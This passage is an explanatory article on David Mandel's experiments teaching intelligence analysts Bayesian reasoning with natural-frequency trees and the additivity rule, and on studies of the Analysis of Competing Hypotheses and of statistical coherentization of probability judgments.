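# David R. Mandel's experiments on teaching Bayesian reasoning to intelligence analysts

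## The reasoning error that the training was meant to correct

David R. Mandel is a psychologist who studies how intelligence analysts judge probabilities and whether teaching can improve their judgments. According to Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, he is a senior scientist at the Toronto centre of Defence Research and Development Canada, the government's defence research agency, and an adjunct professor of psychology at York University. In *Canadian Perspectives*, a talk at a US National Academy of Sciences workshop, Mandel (2009) said his research group's purpose was to support Canada's defence and security community through applied behavioural science. One of the group's early projects was a twenty-minute lesson in probability.

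Analysts need probability because their evidence is usually partial and rarely settles anything. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) points out that policymakers facing uncertainty want judgments and forecasts from them. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an early case for probability methods by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the movement is twice as likely when war is coming as when it is not, it should raise the analyst's estimate of war, but it doesn't prove that war is coming. The report may also be false, since sources vary in reliability. So analysts have to keep adjusting their estimates, by amounts that depend on how strong each piece of evidence is. Yet few analysts, if any, learn how to do this, according to *Instruction in information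 structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015). More often, they get a short lesson on bias, with advice such as "beware of overconfidence".

### A positive test for explosive residue

In the 2009 talk, Mandel posed a problem of the kind the lesson teaches. An analyst suspects that a target is an insurgent, and the target tests positive for explosive residue. In this area, 10% of the population are insurgents. The test is positive for 90% of insurgents and 40% of everyone else. What is the probability that the target is an insurgent?

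An answer somewhere near 90% comes easily, because the test catches nine insurgents in ten. The correct answer is 20%.

The rule that gives it is Bayes' theorem, which combines a base rate (how common something is in the population before anyone considers evidence about the individual case) with the strength of the evidence. The result is a posterior probability, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Write H for "the target is an insurgent" and D for the positive test, and read P(H|D) as "the probability of H given D". The long form of the theorem is then:

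P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) ÷ [P(H) × P(D|H) + P(not H) × P(D|not H)]

With the figures from the example:

P(H|D) = (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ [(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.40)] = 0.09 ÷ 0.45 = 0.20

The number 0.90 is both the share of insurgents who test positive and, by coincidence, the share of the population who are not insurgents. The top of the fraction covers insurgents who test positive, and the bottom covers everyone who tests positive. Because insurgents are a small minority, even a moderate rate of false alarms among the other 90% produces far more positive results than the insurgents do.

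The test is still useful, because it doubles the probability from 10% to 20%. Zlotnick used a version of the theorem that makes this easier to see. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25, so the new odds are 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, which is one chance in five, or 20%.

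Now do the sum with people. Imagine 1,000 inhabitants of the area:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not insurgents | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The target is one of the 450 people who test positive, and 90 of those are insurgents, so the probability that the target is an insurgent is 90 ÷ 450, or 20%. These counts are natural frequencies, psychologists' term for statistics given as numbers of cases from one population instead of percentages. Mandel drew them as a natural-sampling tree, a diagram that splits the 1,000 people into groups of 100 and 900, then splits each group by test result.

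The counts leave less to calculate. Someone working from the percentages has to find the share of non-insurgents by subtraction, multiply twice, add, and divide, while someone who has the counts only adds 90 to 360 and divides 90 by the total. The base rate needs no separate step because the counts already include it. There are 360 false alarms and only 90 true ones because there are nine times as many non-insurgents. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, a review of research on improving such judgments, add that turning the counts back into percentages of each group destroys this advantage. The figures "90% of insurgents" and "40% of the rest" no longer reflect how big the two groups are.

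The saving is smaller for an analyst who receives percentages and has to build the tree. The analyst still has to multiply (10% of 1,000, then 90% of 100, and so on), but each multiplication is simple and gives a number of people that the analyst can picture. The tutorial in the 2015 experiment teaches this step, using the insurgent example for most of its classes.

The calculation in the example treats the target as a random member of the local population, but the analyst already suspected him, presumably for some reason. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, makes the general point with a medical case. A woman with several known risk factors for breast cancer would underestimate her danger if she started from the rate for all women of her age. Similarly, if earlier intelligence had put the target's chance of being an insurgent at 50%, the positive test would raise it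 to about 69%, not 20%. The theorem works with either starting figure, and choosing between them may well be the harder part of the analyst's job. Mandel concludes that exercises like this test whether people can combine statistics, and that "statistical inference" would be a better label for them than "Bayesian reasoning", because nobody in them revises an existing belief after receiving new information.

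### Judgments can agree with one another and still be wrong

Coherence is the agreement of a person's probability judgments with one another and with the rules of probability. The simplest of those rules for present purposes is additivity: if exactly one of two hypotheses is true, their probabilities must sum to 100%. The target either is an insurgent or is not, so an analyst who judges both possibilities should give two numbers that make 100%. Accuracy is a different matter. It is the closeness of a judgment to the truth, or to the correct calculated value where there is one. Two analysts looking at the positive test might answer as follows:

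- Insurgent 20%, not an insurgent 80%. The sum is 100%, and both figures are right.
- Insurgent 90%, not an insurgent 10%. The sum is 100%, and both figures are off by 70 points.

Additivity doesn't distinguish these two analysts. Bayes' theorem, which is also a rule of coherence, does, because the second analyst's estimates don't fit the statistics in the problem. But even an analyst who obeys both rules can be inaccurate about the world. Suppose the 10% figure comes from a bad survey and 40% of the population are really insurgents. The analyst who says 20% has then reasoned correctly from the numbers given, but the right answer is 60%.

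Additivity is useful because a violation shows that something is wrong before anyone knows the truth, which in intelligence work may emerge late or never. An analyst who says "90% an insurgent" and "40% not an insurgent" has made a mistake, whatever the target turns out to be. The check also works, up to a point, on probabilities expressed in words. Mandel observes that "almost certain that it's A" and "fifty-fifty that it's not A" cannot both be right.

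### Two ways to reach the wrong answer

The incoherent pair of 90% and 40% consists of the two test statistics from the insurgent problem, copied into the answer. This is the inverse fallacy, which is answering with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis when the question asks for the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. A person who makes this error turns "nine in ten insurgents test positive" into "nine in ten who test positive are insurgents". The two sentences sound alike, but the second is false here by a wide margin.

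The older explanation for such errors is neglect of base rates. On that account, people compare the two test statistics but ignore how common insurgents are. They would then answer 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.40), or about 69%, which is too high but below the 90% that the inverse fallacy gives. Mandel made the same comparison in 2014 using a well-known problem about breast cancer screening, in which 1% of women have cancer and mammograms are positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it.

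| | Bayes' theorem | Base rate neglected | Inverse fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgent problem | 20% | 69% | 90% |
| Mammography problem | 7.8% | 89% | 80% |

When the physician David Eddy gave the mammography problem to other physicians, most answered between 70% and 80%. These answers are closer to what the inverse fallacy predicts than to what base-rate neglect predicts, and Mandel takes them as support for the inverse fallacy. The support is modest because the two predictions differ by only nine percentage points, and people who neglected the base rate and then lowered their answer slightly would give similar answers.

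The two errors overlap. Anyone who copies the 90% has also ignored the base rate, as Dawes, Mirels, Gold and colleagues (1993) state explicitly in *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. But a person can ignore the base rate and still combine the test statistics sensibly. Mandel cites work by the psychologist Christopher Wolfe on which facts people look up when they solve these problems. The more attention people gave to the probability of the evidence given the main hypothesis, the less they gave to the base rate. So some apparent neglect of base rates may be a by-product of the inverse fallacy.

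To separate the two, an experimenter needs problems in which neglecting the base rate does no harm. Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, built such problems. They gave 45 participants a series of them and asked for both probabilities each time, that of the hypothesis and that of its alternative. The two categories in every problem were equally common. With base rates of 50% each, the base rates cancel out of Bayes' theorem:

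P(H|D) = P(D|H) ÷ [P(D|H) + P(D|not H)]

A person who neglects base rates would do exactly this calculation and so would get every problem right. Any errors must therefore have another source.

In his later account of the study, Mandel reports that most participants violated Bayes' theorem, and that their errors were in the direction consistent with the inverse fallacy. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the first and 20% of the second have a certain trait. A person with the trait has a 75% chance of belonging to the first group and a 25% chance of belonging to the second. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy answers 60% and 20%, which sum to 80%. If the shares are 80% and 40%, the same mistake produces a sum of 120%. Participants' totals likewise fell below 100% when the inverse probabilities summed to less than 100%, and rose above it when they summed to more. Neglect of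 base rates cannot produce this pattern, because someone who ignores base rates but otherwise applies the formula still gives two answers that sum to 100%.

This is good evidence that the inverse fallacy is a separate error and that it matters, though it probably doesn't fully explain participants' answers. When Mandel later averaged the totals across the study, the result was about 92%, so participants seem to have leaned towards low totals in general as well as towards the inverse probabilities. Professionals' errors may be even harder to explain. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, a 2022 study of how doctors read the output of computer systems that flag possible disease, tested both explanations and found that neither fully accounted for the radiologists' answers. A statistical model that included the base rate fitted their answers significantly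 differently from one that left it out, which should not happen if the radiologists were ignoring the base rate.

### Why counts help

Natural frequencies reduce these errors, whatever their mix. In an experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage that Mandel cites, stating the mammography problem in counts more than doubled the share of correct answers. Psychologists have argued for decades about the reason. Some hold that counts make the nested sets visible, so people can see that the 90 insurgents are part of the 450 people who test positive. A closely related explanation is that counts require less arithmetic. Brase and Hill favour a third view, which they call ecological rationality. On this view, the mind handles counts more readily than percentages because people have always learned about the world by meeting cases one at a time.

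Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Brase that described the problem in "chances" out of a total, which a reader could take as counts or as probabilities. Participants who took the chances as counts did better, even though the numbers and arithmetic were identical. This is evidence against the idea that easier arithmetic alone explains the better performance. But the experiment did not assign participants to an interpretation, and those who thought in counts may have been better at such problems anyway.

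*Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, Mandel and Navarrete's 2015 editorial to a collection of papers on the subject, calls the debate between natural frequencies and nested sets passé. It cites Brase and Hill's review as evidence of wide agreement that counts help by clarifying the nested sets, which makes a problem easier to picture and compute. But the review describes the explanations as "hotly contested", so the agreement may be narrower than the editorial suggests. The training study did not depend on why counts help. Mandel started from the practical finding that people reason better when they receive counts, which suggested that analysts who learn to turn percentages into counts might reason better too.

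## The 2015 experiment with 43 analyst trainees

Mandel tested the lesson on 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School for Military Intelligence in Kingston, Ontario. Fifteen were on a junior course, open to anyone who had completed Grade 10. Sixteen were on an intermediate course that required an undergraduate degree, and 12 were on a senior course for people who had passed the intermediate one. More than 90% were men. They took part during class time, without pay, and nobody refused.

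In a single session, the trainees worked alone through a booklet of eight probability problems for about fifteen minutes, took the lesson, and then spent about fifteen minutes on a second booklet. The second booklet used the same numbers as the first in a different order and with different story details, so the two were equally hard. Mandel compared each trainee's answers before and after the lesson. He had no comparison group that did both booklets without the lesson.

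### The lesson

The lesson opened with the positive-test problem about the suspected insurgent. (The senior class, which went first, got a medical version with the same structure. The school's senior instructor thought insurgents more relevant for the other two classes.) Trainees first wrote down their own estimate. The experimenter then worked through the solution on a screen, in four steps:

1. Draw the tree. Start with a round number of people, split them by the base rate, and split each group by test result.
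2. Find the cases that fit the evidence, which here means everyone who tests positive.
3. Find the cases among them that fit the hypothesis, which means the insurgents who test positive.
4. Divide the second number by the first.

The slides showed the relevant boxes of the tree in colour and included advice to work out the denominator before the numerator, because the numerator is always part of the denominator. This order helps because someone who begins with the insurgents can easily divide the 90 who test positive by all 100 insurgents, which gives 90% and repeats the inverse fallacy. When the trainees compared the solution with their own estimates, many remarked that they had been wrong, and some admitted that they hadn't known how to combine the figures at all.

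The next example used the same story with a negative test result. In the tree from Mandel's 2009 talk, 10 insurgents and 540 other people test negative, 550 in all. The probability that a target with a negative test is an insurgent is therefore 10 ÷ 550, or about 2%. A third example covered the probability that the same target is not an insurgent, which is 540 ÷ 550, or about 98%. Because 10% of insurgents and 60% of everyone else test negative, a person who copied the test statistics would have answered 10% and 60%, which sum to 70% instead of 100%.

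The experimenter pointed out that the two correct answers sum to 100% and that this was no coincidence. The next slide stated the additivity rule and described violations of it as incoherent. The lesson therefore taught both a method for calculating a posterior probability and a rule for checking a pair of answers. Most of the published results concern the rule.

### The mystery people

The test problems had a different setting. Trainees imagined they were game show contestants who would meet eight "mystery people", each from either Group A or Group B. The host asked each person about an attribute, such as smoking, and the person answered yes or no. Trainees also learned what percentage of each group had the attribute. They then wrote down two chances, each from 0 to 100, one that the person belonged to Group A and one that the person belonged to Group B, and circled the group they thought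 was right.

In one problem, the mystery person has the attribute, as do 98% of Group A and 58% of Group B. The wording that Mandel showed in 2009 gave each group 100 members, so the tree needs no multiplication. The attribute is shared by 98 people in Group A and 58 in Group B, 156 in total. The probability that the person belongs to Group A is 98 ÷ 156, or 63%, and the probability that the person belongs to Group B is 58 ÷ 156, or 37%. A trainee who commits the inverse fallacy writes 98% and 58%, which sum to 156%.

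The eight problems used four sets of figures, each presented once with a person who had the attribute and once with a person who lacked it.

| Group A members who match the person | Group B members who match | Correct answers (A, B) | Sum under the inverse fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 2% | 95%, 5% | 44% |
| 60% | 20% | 75%, 25% | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 67%, 33% | 120% |
| 98% | 58% | 63%, 37% | 156% |

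When the person lacked the attribute, trainees had the extra step of working out what percentage of each group lacked it. If 58% of Group A and 98% of Group B have the attribute, the calculation uses the 42% and 2% who lack it.

The design comes from the 2002 study, so the inverse fallacy should again produce sums below 100% on half the problems and above 100% on the other half. Participants in most earlier experiments judged only one hypothesis, so those experiments could not have detected this pattern.

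### Sums moved towards 100%

The trainees' two answers summed to 91% on average before the lesson and 99% afterwards, a change that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.012). About four fifths of the increase came from the problems where the inverse fallacy predicts low sums.

| | Average sum if everyone committed the inverse fallacy | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with predicted sums below 100% | 62% | 83% (75–90%) | 95% (91–99%) |
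| Problems with predicted sums above 100% | 138% | 99% (91–107%) | 102% (99–105%) |

Mandel finds the second row encouraging. Some earlier interventions seem to have raised everyone's probabilities, which would improve low sums and make the others worse. This lesson raised the low sums and left the average of the others roughly unchanged.

However, the average would also be 100% if half the trainees were at 80% and half at 120%. The confidence interval in the second row narrowed from 16 points to 6, so the trainees' answers on those problems became much more alike even though their average hardly changed. The lesson may have helped there too, by correcting errors in both directions.

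The inverse fallacy only partly explains the pattern. If every trainee had committed it, the two kinds of problem would have differed by 76 points before the lesson, but they differed by 16. Sums on the second kind should also have risen above 100%, as they did in 2002, and they didn't. Mandel concedes that the fallacy alone can't explain why sums were too low overall. The problems with the most extreme predictions (44% and 156%) also didn't differ significantly from the milder ones, although a sample of 43 could easily miss a modest difference. Probably some trainees were copying the statistics and others were doing something else that led to low answers.

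The weakest trainees seem to have gained the most. Mandel averaged each person's sums, and the range of these averages fell from 88 points to 26. People with unusually bad scores tend to do better on a second attempt even without training, but that tendency doesn't by itself narrow the spread of a whole group's scores.

For this comparison, Mandel excluded three trainees who had answered fifty-fifty on at least five of the first eight problems. Such answers sum to 100%, but he reads them as meaning "don't know". None of the three answered this way after the lesson, and excluding them made almost no difference to the main result. Among the remaining 40, the share whose answers summed to 100% on all eight problems rose from 54% before the lesson to 83% after it.

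The trainees' choices also became more consistent with their probabilities, even though the lesson never mentioned choices. Before the lesson, 53% always circled the group to which they had given the higher probability. Afterwards, 83% did (p = 0.002). But in Mandel's list of the problems, Group A was the likelier group in all eight, so trainees who had noticed this by the second booklet could have started favouring A in both their probabilities and their choices.

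Experience made no detectable difference to the trainees' errors. The level of a trainee's course had a correlation of −0.07 with the average direction of error and −0.15 with its size, and neither was significant. With so few trainees, a correlation of −0.15 is compatible with anything from a moderate benefit of experience to a slight disadvantage. Only the senior class saw the medical version of the lesson, so differences between the classes after the lesson are harder to interpret.

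### Accuracy, and some figures that cannot be right

Mandel writes that an improvement in how closely trainees' answers sum to 100% implies an improvement in their average agreement with Bayes' theorem. This is arithmetically correct, because the right answers always sum to 100%. If a trainee's two answers sum to 91%, their errors must total −9 points. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so a better sum doesn't necessarily mean more accurate answers. A trainee who reverses the right answers, giving 37% and 63% instead of 63% and 37%, still has a perfect sum and an average error of zero.

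The size of the errors, ignoring direction, is a better guide. Across both booklets, trainees' answers for the likelier group were off by 14.4 points on average. Mandel reports that the lesson reduced errors more for that group than for the less likely one, where there was less to correct. This is the paper's best evidence that the trainees' answers became more accurate and did not merely add up better. The evidence would be easier to judge if he had also reported the share of exactly correct answers, the usual measure in this field.

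The paper reports an average error of 0.9 points for the less likely group, with a standard error of 1.1. These figures cannot both be right, because the standard error of a set of non-negative numbers cannot exceed their average. An average of 9 points would fit the other statistics, so the paper probably misplaced the decimal point.

A more confusing passage in the paper gives the average share of a trainee's answers that summed to 100% as 75% before the lesson and 56% after it, yet describes the change as an improvement. The two numbers look reversed, but swapping them doesn't fully fix the problem. If 83% of trainees gave answers that summed to 100% on all eight problems after the lesson, the average share must be at least 83%, not 75%. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or "consistently additive" meant something looser than summing to 100% on all eight problems.

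The same passage calls the effect large, with a Cohen's d of 0.91. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The reported value is close to the 0.92 given by a formula for two separate groups (2t ÷ √df), but this experiment measured the same people twice. Dividing the 19-point difference by the average of the two standard deviations gives about 0.5, which is better described as a medium effect. The improvement is still statistically significant.

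None of these slips touches the average sums of 91% and 99%, which agree with the breakdown by type of problem.

### How much of the gain came from the lesson

Practice could explain part of it. The trainees had solved eight problems of the same form before they opened the second booklet. They had received no feedback, so practice alone probably taught them little about Bayes' theorem, but it may well have taught them how the task worked, including that the two answers were related.

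Studies with comparison groups show why this matters. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review several in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. In one, by Talboy and Schneider, people took a tutorial of less than ten minutes and then solved problems that already gave the statistics as counts. About 70% to 72% of them got at least one right, but so did just under 55% of the control group. Most of those who succeeded after the tutorial would probably have succeeded without it. But Sirota and colleagues found large improvements over an untrained group, and Steib and colleagues, in a trial with 515 law and medical students, reported gains from all four of the courses they compared with a control. Mandel's lesson therefore likely did more than practice would have done, though how much more is unknown.

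It is also unclear which part of the lesson worked. The trainees had just heard that the probabilities of two complementary hypotheses must sum to 100%, and the main measure was whether their answers did. A trainee could score perfectly on it by guessing the first answer and subtracting it from 100, without drawing a tree. The smaller errors on the likelier group suggest that the trainees did more than this. Still, the most informative comparison might have been with a class that heard only the additivity rule, in a single sentence. If that class had improved as much, the tree would have contributed little to the main result. Mandel chose the tree because earlier research had already shown that it helps, and he did not set out to separate the parts of the lesson.

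The layout of the booklets also favoured additivity. The two judgments came one directly after the other, so trainees could see their first number when they wrote the second. Mandel says this probably explains why over half the trainees were consistently additive even before the lesson, and he describes the conditions as "near ideal". In other studies, people's answers were less often additive when unrelated questions separated the two judgments. An analyst who estimates the chance of an attack and, days later, the chance of no attack has this harder task. Mandel recommends testing the lesson with the judgments spaced apart.

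The most serious limit is that the groups were equal in size, which I think is also the one a reader of the paper's title could most easily miss.

The trainees knew that each mystery person was equally likely to come from Group A or Group B. As in the 2002 study, someone who ignored base rates could therefore still get every problem right. That design suits a test of the inverse fallacy but is much less suitable for testing this lesson, because the tree's main advantage is that it builds the base rate into the counts, and no problem in either booklet required that. A trainee could have answered all eight mystery-person problems correctly after the lesson and still have said 69% for the insurgent problem, where the answer is 20%.

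### From the interim report to Canadian courses

Mandel had presented early results of this work in a May 2009 talk. By then, 32 trainees had taken the twenty-minute lesson, 19 from the junior course and 13 from the senior one. He reported that the training showed promise for improving both accuracy and coherence, and that the two classes did not differ on either. The 2015 sample has fewer juniors (15) and seniors (12), plus the 16 intermediate trainees, so it cannot be just the earlier sample with a class added. Neither account explains how the two samples are related.

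In the talk, Mandel also announced a study planned for June 2009, with a follow-up test one week after training to measure how much of the skill trainees kept. The 2015 paper contains no delayed test. In it, Mandel says his results cannot show long-term effects, and he relies on other studies that found lasting benefits from similar instruction. The National Research Council's *Field Evaluation in the Intelligence and Counterintelligence Context* (2010), a summary of the workshop at which he spoke, describes a significant increase in accuracy and coherence "after just a brief training". Its account of his talk mentions no follow-up either, though he spoke before the study was due to run.

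According to the National Research Council, some of the issues and training protocols that Mandel's group studied had already led to changes in the school's curriculum. The council gives the Bayesian lesson as an example of the group's work but does not specify whether it was among the changes. Mandel reported in 2015 that some intelligence courses in Canada had adopted the method, but that it remained unclear how much such training would affect the quality of intelligence analysis.

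## Tests of a standard analytic technique and of statistical correction

Some Canadian courses took up Mandel's lesson, but intelligence agencies in several countries were already teaching a different remedy for poor judgment, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised it to stop analysts settling too early on a favourite explanation. ACH is one of a family of step-by-step procedures called structured analytic techniques. After the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 US law made these techniques compulsory in intelligence production. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) object in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that agencies adopted most of these techniques because they looked sensible, and hardly tested them.

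### How ACH scores the evidence

An analyst using ACH draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the items of evidence down the side. The analyst works row by row, rating how consistent each item is with each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst can then remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses. Finally, the analyst adds up the negative ratings in each column and ranks the hypothesis with the total closest to zero as the most likely.

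Mandel and colleagues give an example of what this rule can do:

| | Ratings on five items | ACH score |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

B wins, although four of the five items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B. They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But few hypotheses in intelligence work are universal, and a single report will rarely refute the claim that a particular country is building a nuclear weapon.

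Counting only penalties has some justification, because when items of evidence are independent, Bayes' theorem multiplies their probabilities under each hypothesis, and multiplying by a number below 1 can only lower the result. But ACH assigns the same penalty, zero, to a rating of 2 and a rating of 0. Suppose the five ratings from 2 down to −2 mean that the evidence is 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% probable if the hypothesis is true. All the evidence together then has a probability of 0.066 under A and 0.026 under B. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, A is now 2.5 times as probable as B, but ACH still ranks A second.

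ACH also leaves out base rates. In the insurgent problem, an analyst might rate the positive test as consistent with "insurgent" and mildly inconsistent with "not an insurgent", for scores of 0 and −1. "Insurgent" would then rank first, although its true probability is 20%. The instructions don't define "consistent" either. A British handbook tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, but someone could equally take the word to mean the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which could lead to the inverse fallacy.

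Even analysts who agree about the evidence can end up with different rankings. Suppose five items count weakly against one hypothesis, for a score of −5, and three items count more strongly against another. Depending on how readily an analyst uses −2, the second hypothesis might score −6, −5 or −3, so it can finish behind the first, level with it or ahead. (The 2018 paper uses this example but reverses which analyst would favour which hypothesis. The objection survives the slip.)

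### Fifty analysts and four tribes

To test the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), Mandel and colleagues recruited 50 British intelligence analysts who had signed up for a training course. The analysts had a little over a year's experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, took their ACH training first and then used the technique on a test problem. The other half solved the problem however they liked and took the training afterwards.

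The problem concerned a man detained in a fictional region with four tribes: Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). Analysts learned how common twelve characteristics, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. They gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe, then the probabilities that he was friendly (Bango or Dengo) and hostile (Acanda or Conda).

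If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, as the scoring assumed, the correct answers are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Neglecting base rates leads to errors in this problem, unlike in the mystery-person problems of 2015. Someone who combined all twelve characteristics correctly but treated the tribes as equally common would give Acanda 36% and rank it first, although it is the least likely of the four.

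| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per tribe | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four tribe probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Sum of "friendly" and "hostile" | 95% | 98% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of usefulness ratings with actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Both groups did badly. Random answers would have been off by 33 points on average. Analysts also showed a strong unpacking effect, which is the tendency to judge the parts of a possibility more probable in total than the whole. Their probabilities added up to nearly 100% when they judged only "friendly" and "hostile", but when they judged the same possibilities as four tribes, the total rose by 56 points without ACH and by 82 points with it.

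The results are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that ACH can make judgments worse. The group without a method had lower error and did better on both measures of coherence, but none of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.14 for error, 0.13 for the four-tribe sum and 0.08 for the unpacking effect). The evidence against a benefit is stronger. The confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so a large improvement is unlikely, even though each group had only 25 people. ACH also didn't noticeably improve the ranking of hypotheses, which defenders could argue is its purpose, rather than producing probabilities.

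ACH did make analysts much better at one thing, telling more useful characteristics from less useful ones (p < 0.001). Analysts rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe, and the experimenters compared these ratings with how much knowing the characteristic improves the chance of a correct guess. With no information, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Learning whether the man is under 40 raises that to about 58%, while learning whether he uses social media doesn't raise it at all.

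The ACH group was no more accurate as a result. Among analysts without a set method, those who rated the usefulness of evidence well also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but in the ACH group there was almost no relationship (−0.10). Mandel and his coauthors speculate that analysts using ACH focus on one item of evidence at a time and rely on the method's crude sum to combine them. They had not predicted this result and want it replicated.

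### Correcting the answers by calculation

The same paper tested whether an organisation could improve probabilities after analysts had given them. Coherentization adjusts a person's judgments by calculation so that they obey the rules of probability, while changing them as little as possible. Take an analyst who gives four tribes 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. These sum to 1.4, which is 0.4 too much. The closest set that sums to 1, measured by squared differences, comes from taking 0.1 off each number: 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. (If that would make a number negative, the calculation needs an extra step.)

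The size of the adjustment also measures how incoherent the analyst was. Here it is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. An organisation averaging several analysts' estimates can use this figure to give more weight to the more coherent analysts. In the formula Mandel and colleagues used, a perfectly coherent analyst has a weight of 1 and this one has a weight of e^(−5 × 0.2), or about 0.37.

Coherentization cut the average error from 23 points to 15, or by 35%. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging the answers of just three analysts achieved most of this second reduction. Coherence weighting did slightly worse than a plain average.

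Some comparisons make the 61% fall less impressive as a sign of recovered knowledge. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the figures in the problem, and the other rows come from the paper.

| Answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Analysts' original answers | 23 points |
| The same, coherentized | 15 points |
| The same, coherentized and averaged over 50 analysts | 9 points |
| Random answers | 33 points |
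| Random answers, coherentized | 21 points |
| 25% for every tribe | 13 points |
| The base rates, copied from the question | 10 points |

Coherentization reduced the error of random answers by about the same proportion as it reduced the error of the analysts' answers. The analysts' totals were far too high, so any method that lowered them to 100% would have helped. Averaging also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, because random numbers average out to about 25% per tribe, which is a fairly good answer here. Someone who ignored all twelve characteristics and gave the base rates as answers would have done almost as well as the corrected average of 50 analysts.

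Averaging the analysts' answers did recover some knowledge, though. As more analysts were included, the averaged ranking of the four tribes came steadily closer to the correct one, which didn't happen with random answers. There is also some evidence from real forecasts. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that probabilities from a prediction market, which pools many people's estimates, were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than those in conventional reports. Participants in that market could see the pooled estimate and respond to it, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

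The failure of coherence weighting was surprising because it had worked before. In a 2013 study by Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy, 58 students judged sets of related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. Giving more weight to the more coherent students improved accuracy beyond what coherentization had achieved. This was probably because people who know the answer to a factual question also tend to answer related questions consistently, so coherence helps identify who knows the answer. In the tribe problem, everyone had the same information, so coherence probably couldn't identify who knew more.

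Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the 2013 data together with experiments on statistical problems. They found that weighting can help with both kinds of question, but it helps less when the question format makes coherence trivially easy, and its most extreme forms sometimes reduce accuracy. An analyst's coherence on one task also only weakly predicted accuracy on another, so an agency couldn't test its staff once and keep using the same weights.

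### ACH against Bayes' theorem, and with less certain evidence

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a procedure that combines evidence correctly by asking for the components of Bayes' theorem separately and calculating the answer. Participants standing in for analysts judged three hypotheses. Neither method improved accuracy, and ACH reduced coherence. Coherentization and averaging again produced large gains.

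Neither method handled overlapping evidence properly. Two reports that derive from one source should count as little more than one. But ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap easier to notice. The failure of the Bayesian procedure also matters for Mandel's own lesson, since a correct formula won't give the right answer if the analyst puts the wrong numbers into it.

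These problems gave people exact percentages, which analysts seldom have. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) therefore used vaguer evidence. The experimenters asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check that described one of these possibilities as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with NATO-style reliability codes. Participants had first stated what probability each label meant to them, so the experimenters could calculate the answer that each person's numbers implied.

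In one case those numbers implied a 71% chance, on average, that the suspect was a gang member. Participants said 67%, but they also gave a 51% chance that he was a street artist. Across the cases their sums exceeded 100% by 13 to 21 points, and by more when the evidence was stronger overall. The 2015 trainees' sums had fallen below 100%. After the sums were corrected, participants' answers were on average only 13 points from 50%, while their own numbers implied answers 33 points from it.

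ACH made no significant difference to any of this. Nor did it make people more likely to choose the suspect type they had called more probable, which they did 74% of the time overall. When two cases had the same structure with the roles reversed, answers differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a gap just short of significance (p = 0.051). ACH users also gave weight to uninformative evidence. An item they had rated fifty-fifty moved their scores about a third as much as an item they considered certain. The control group made no such ratings, so ACH may not be the cause.

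This experiment was a weaker test of ACH training than the 2018 one, because participants learned the technique from a single slide and instructions along the way. However, it makes the earlier result harder to attribute to artificially precise evidence.

### What defenders of ACH can still say

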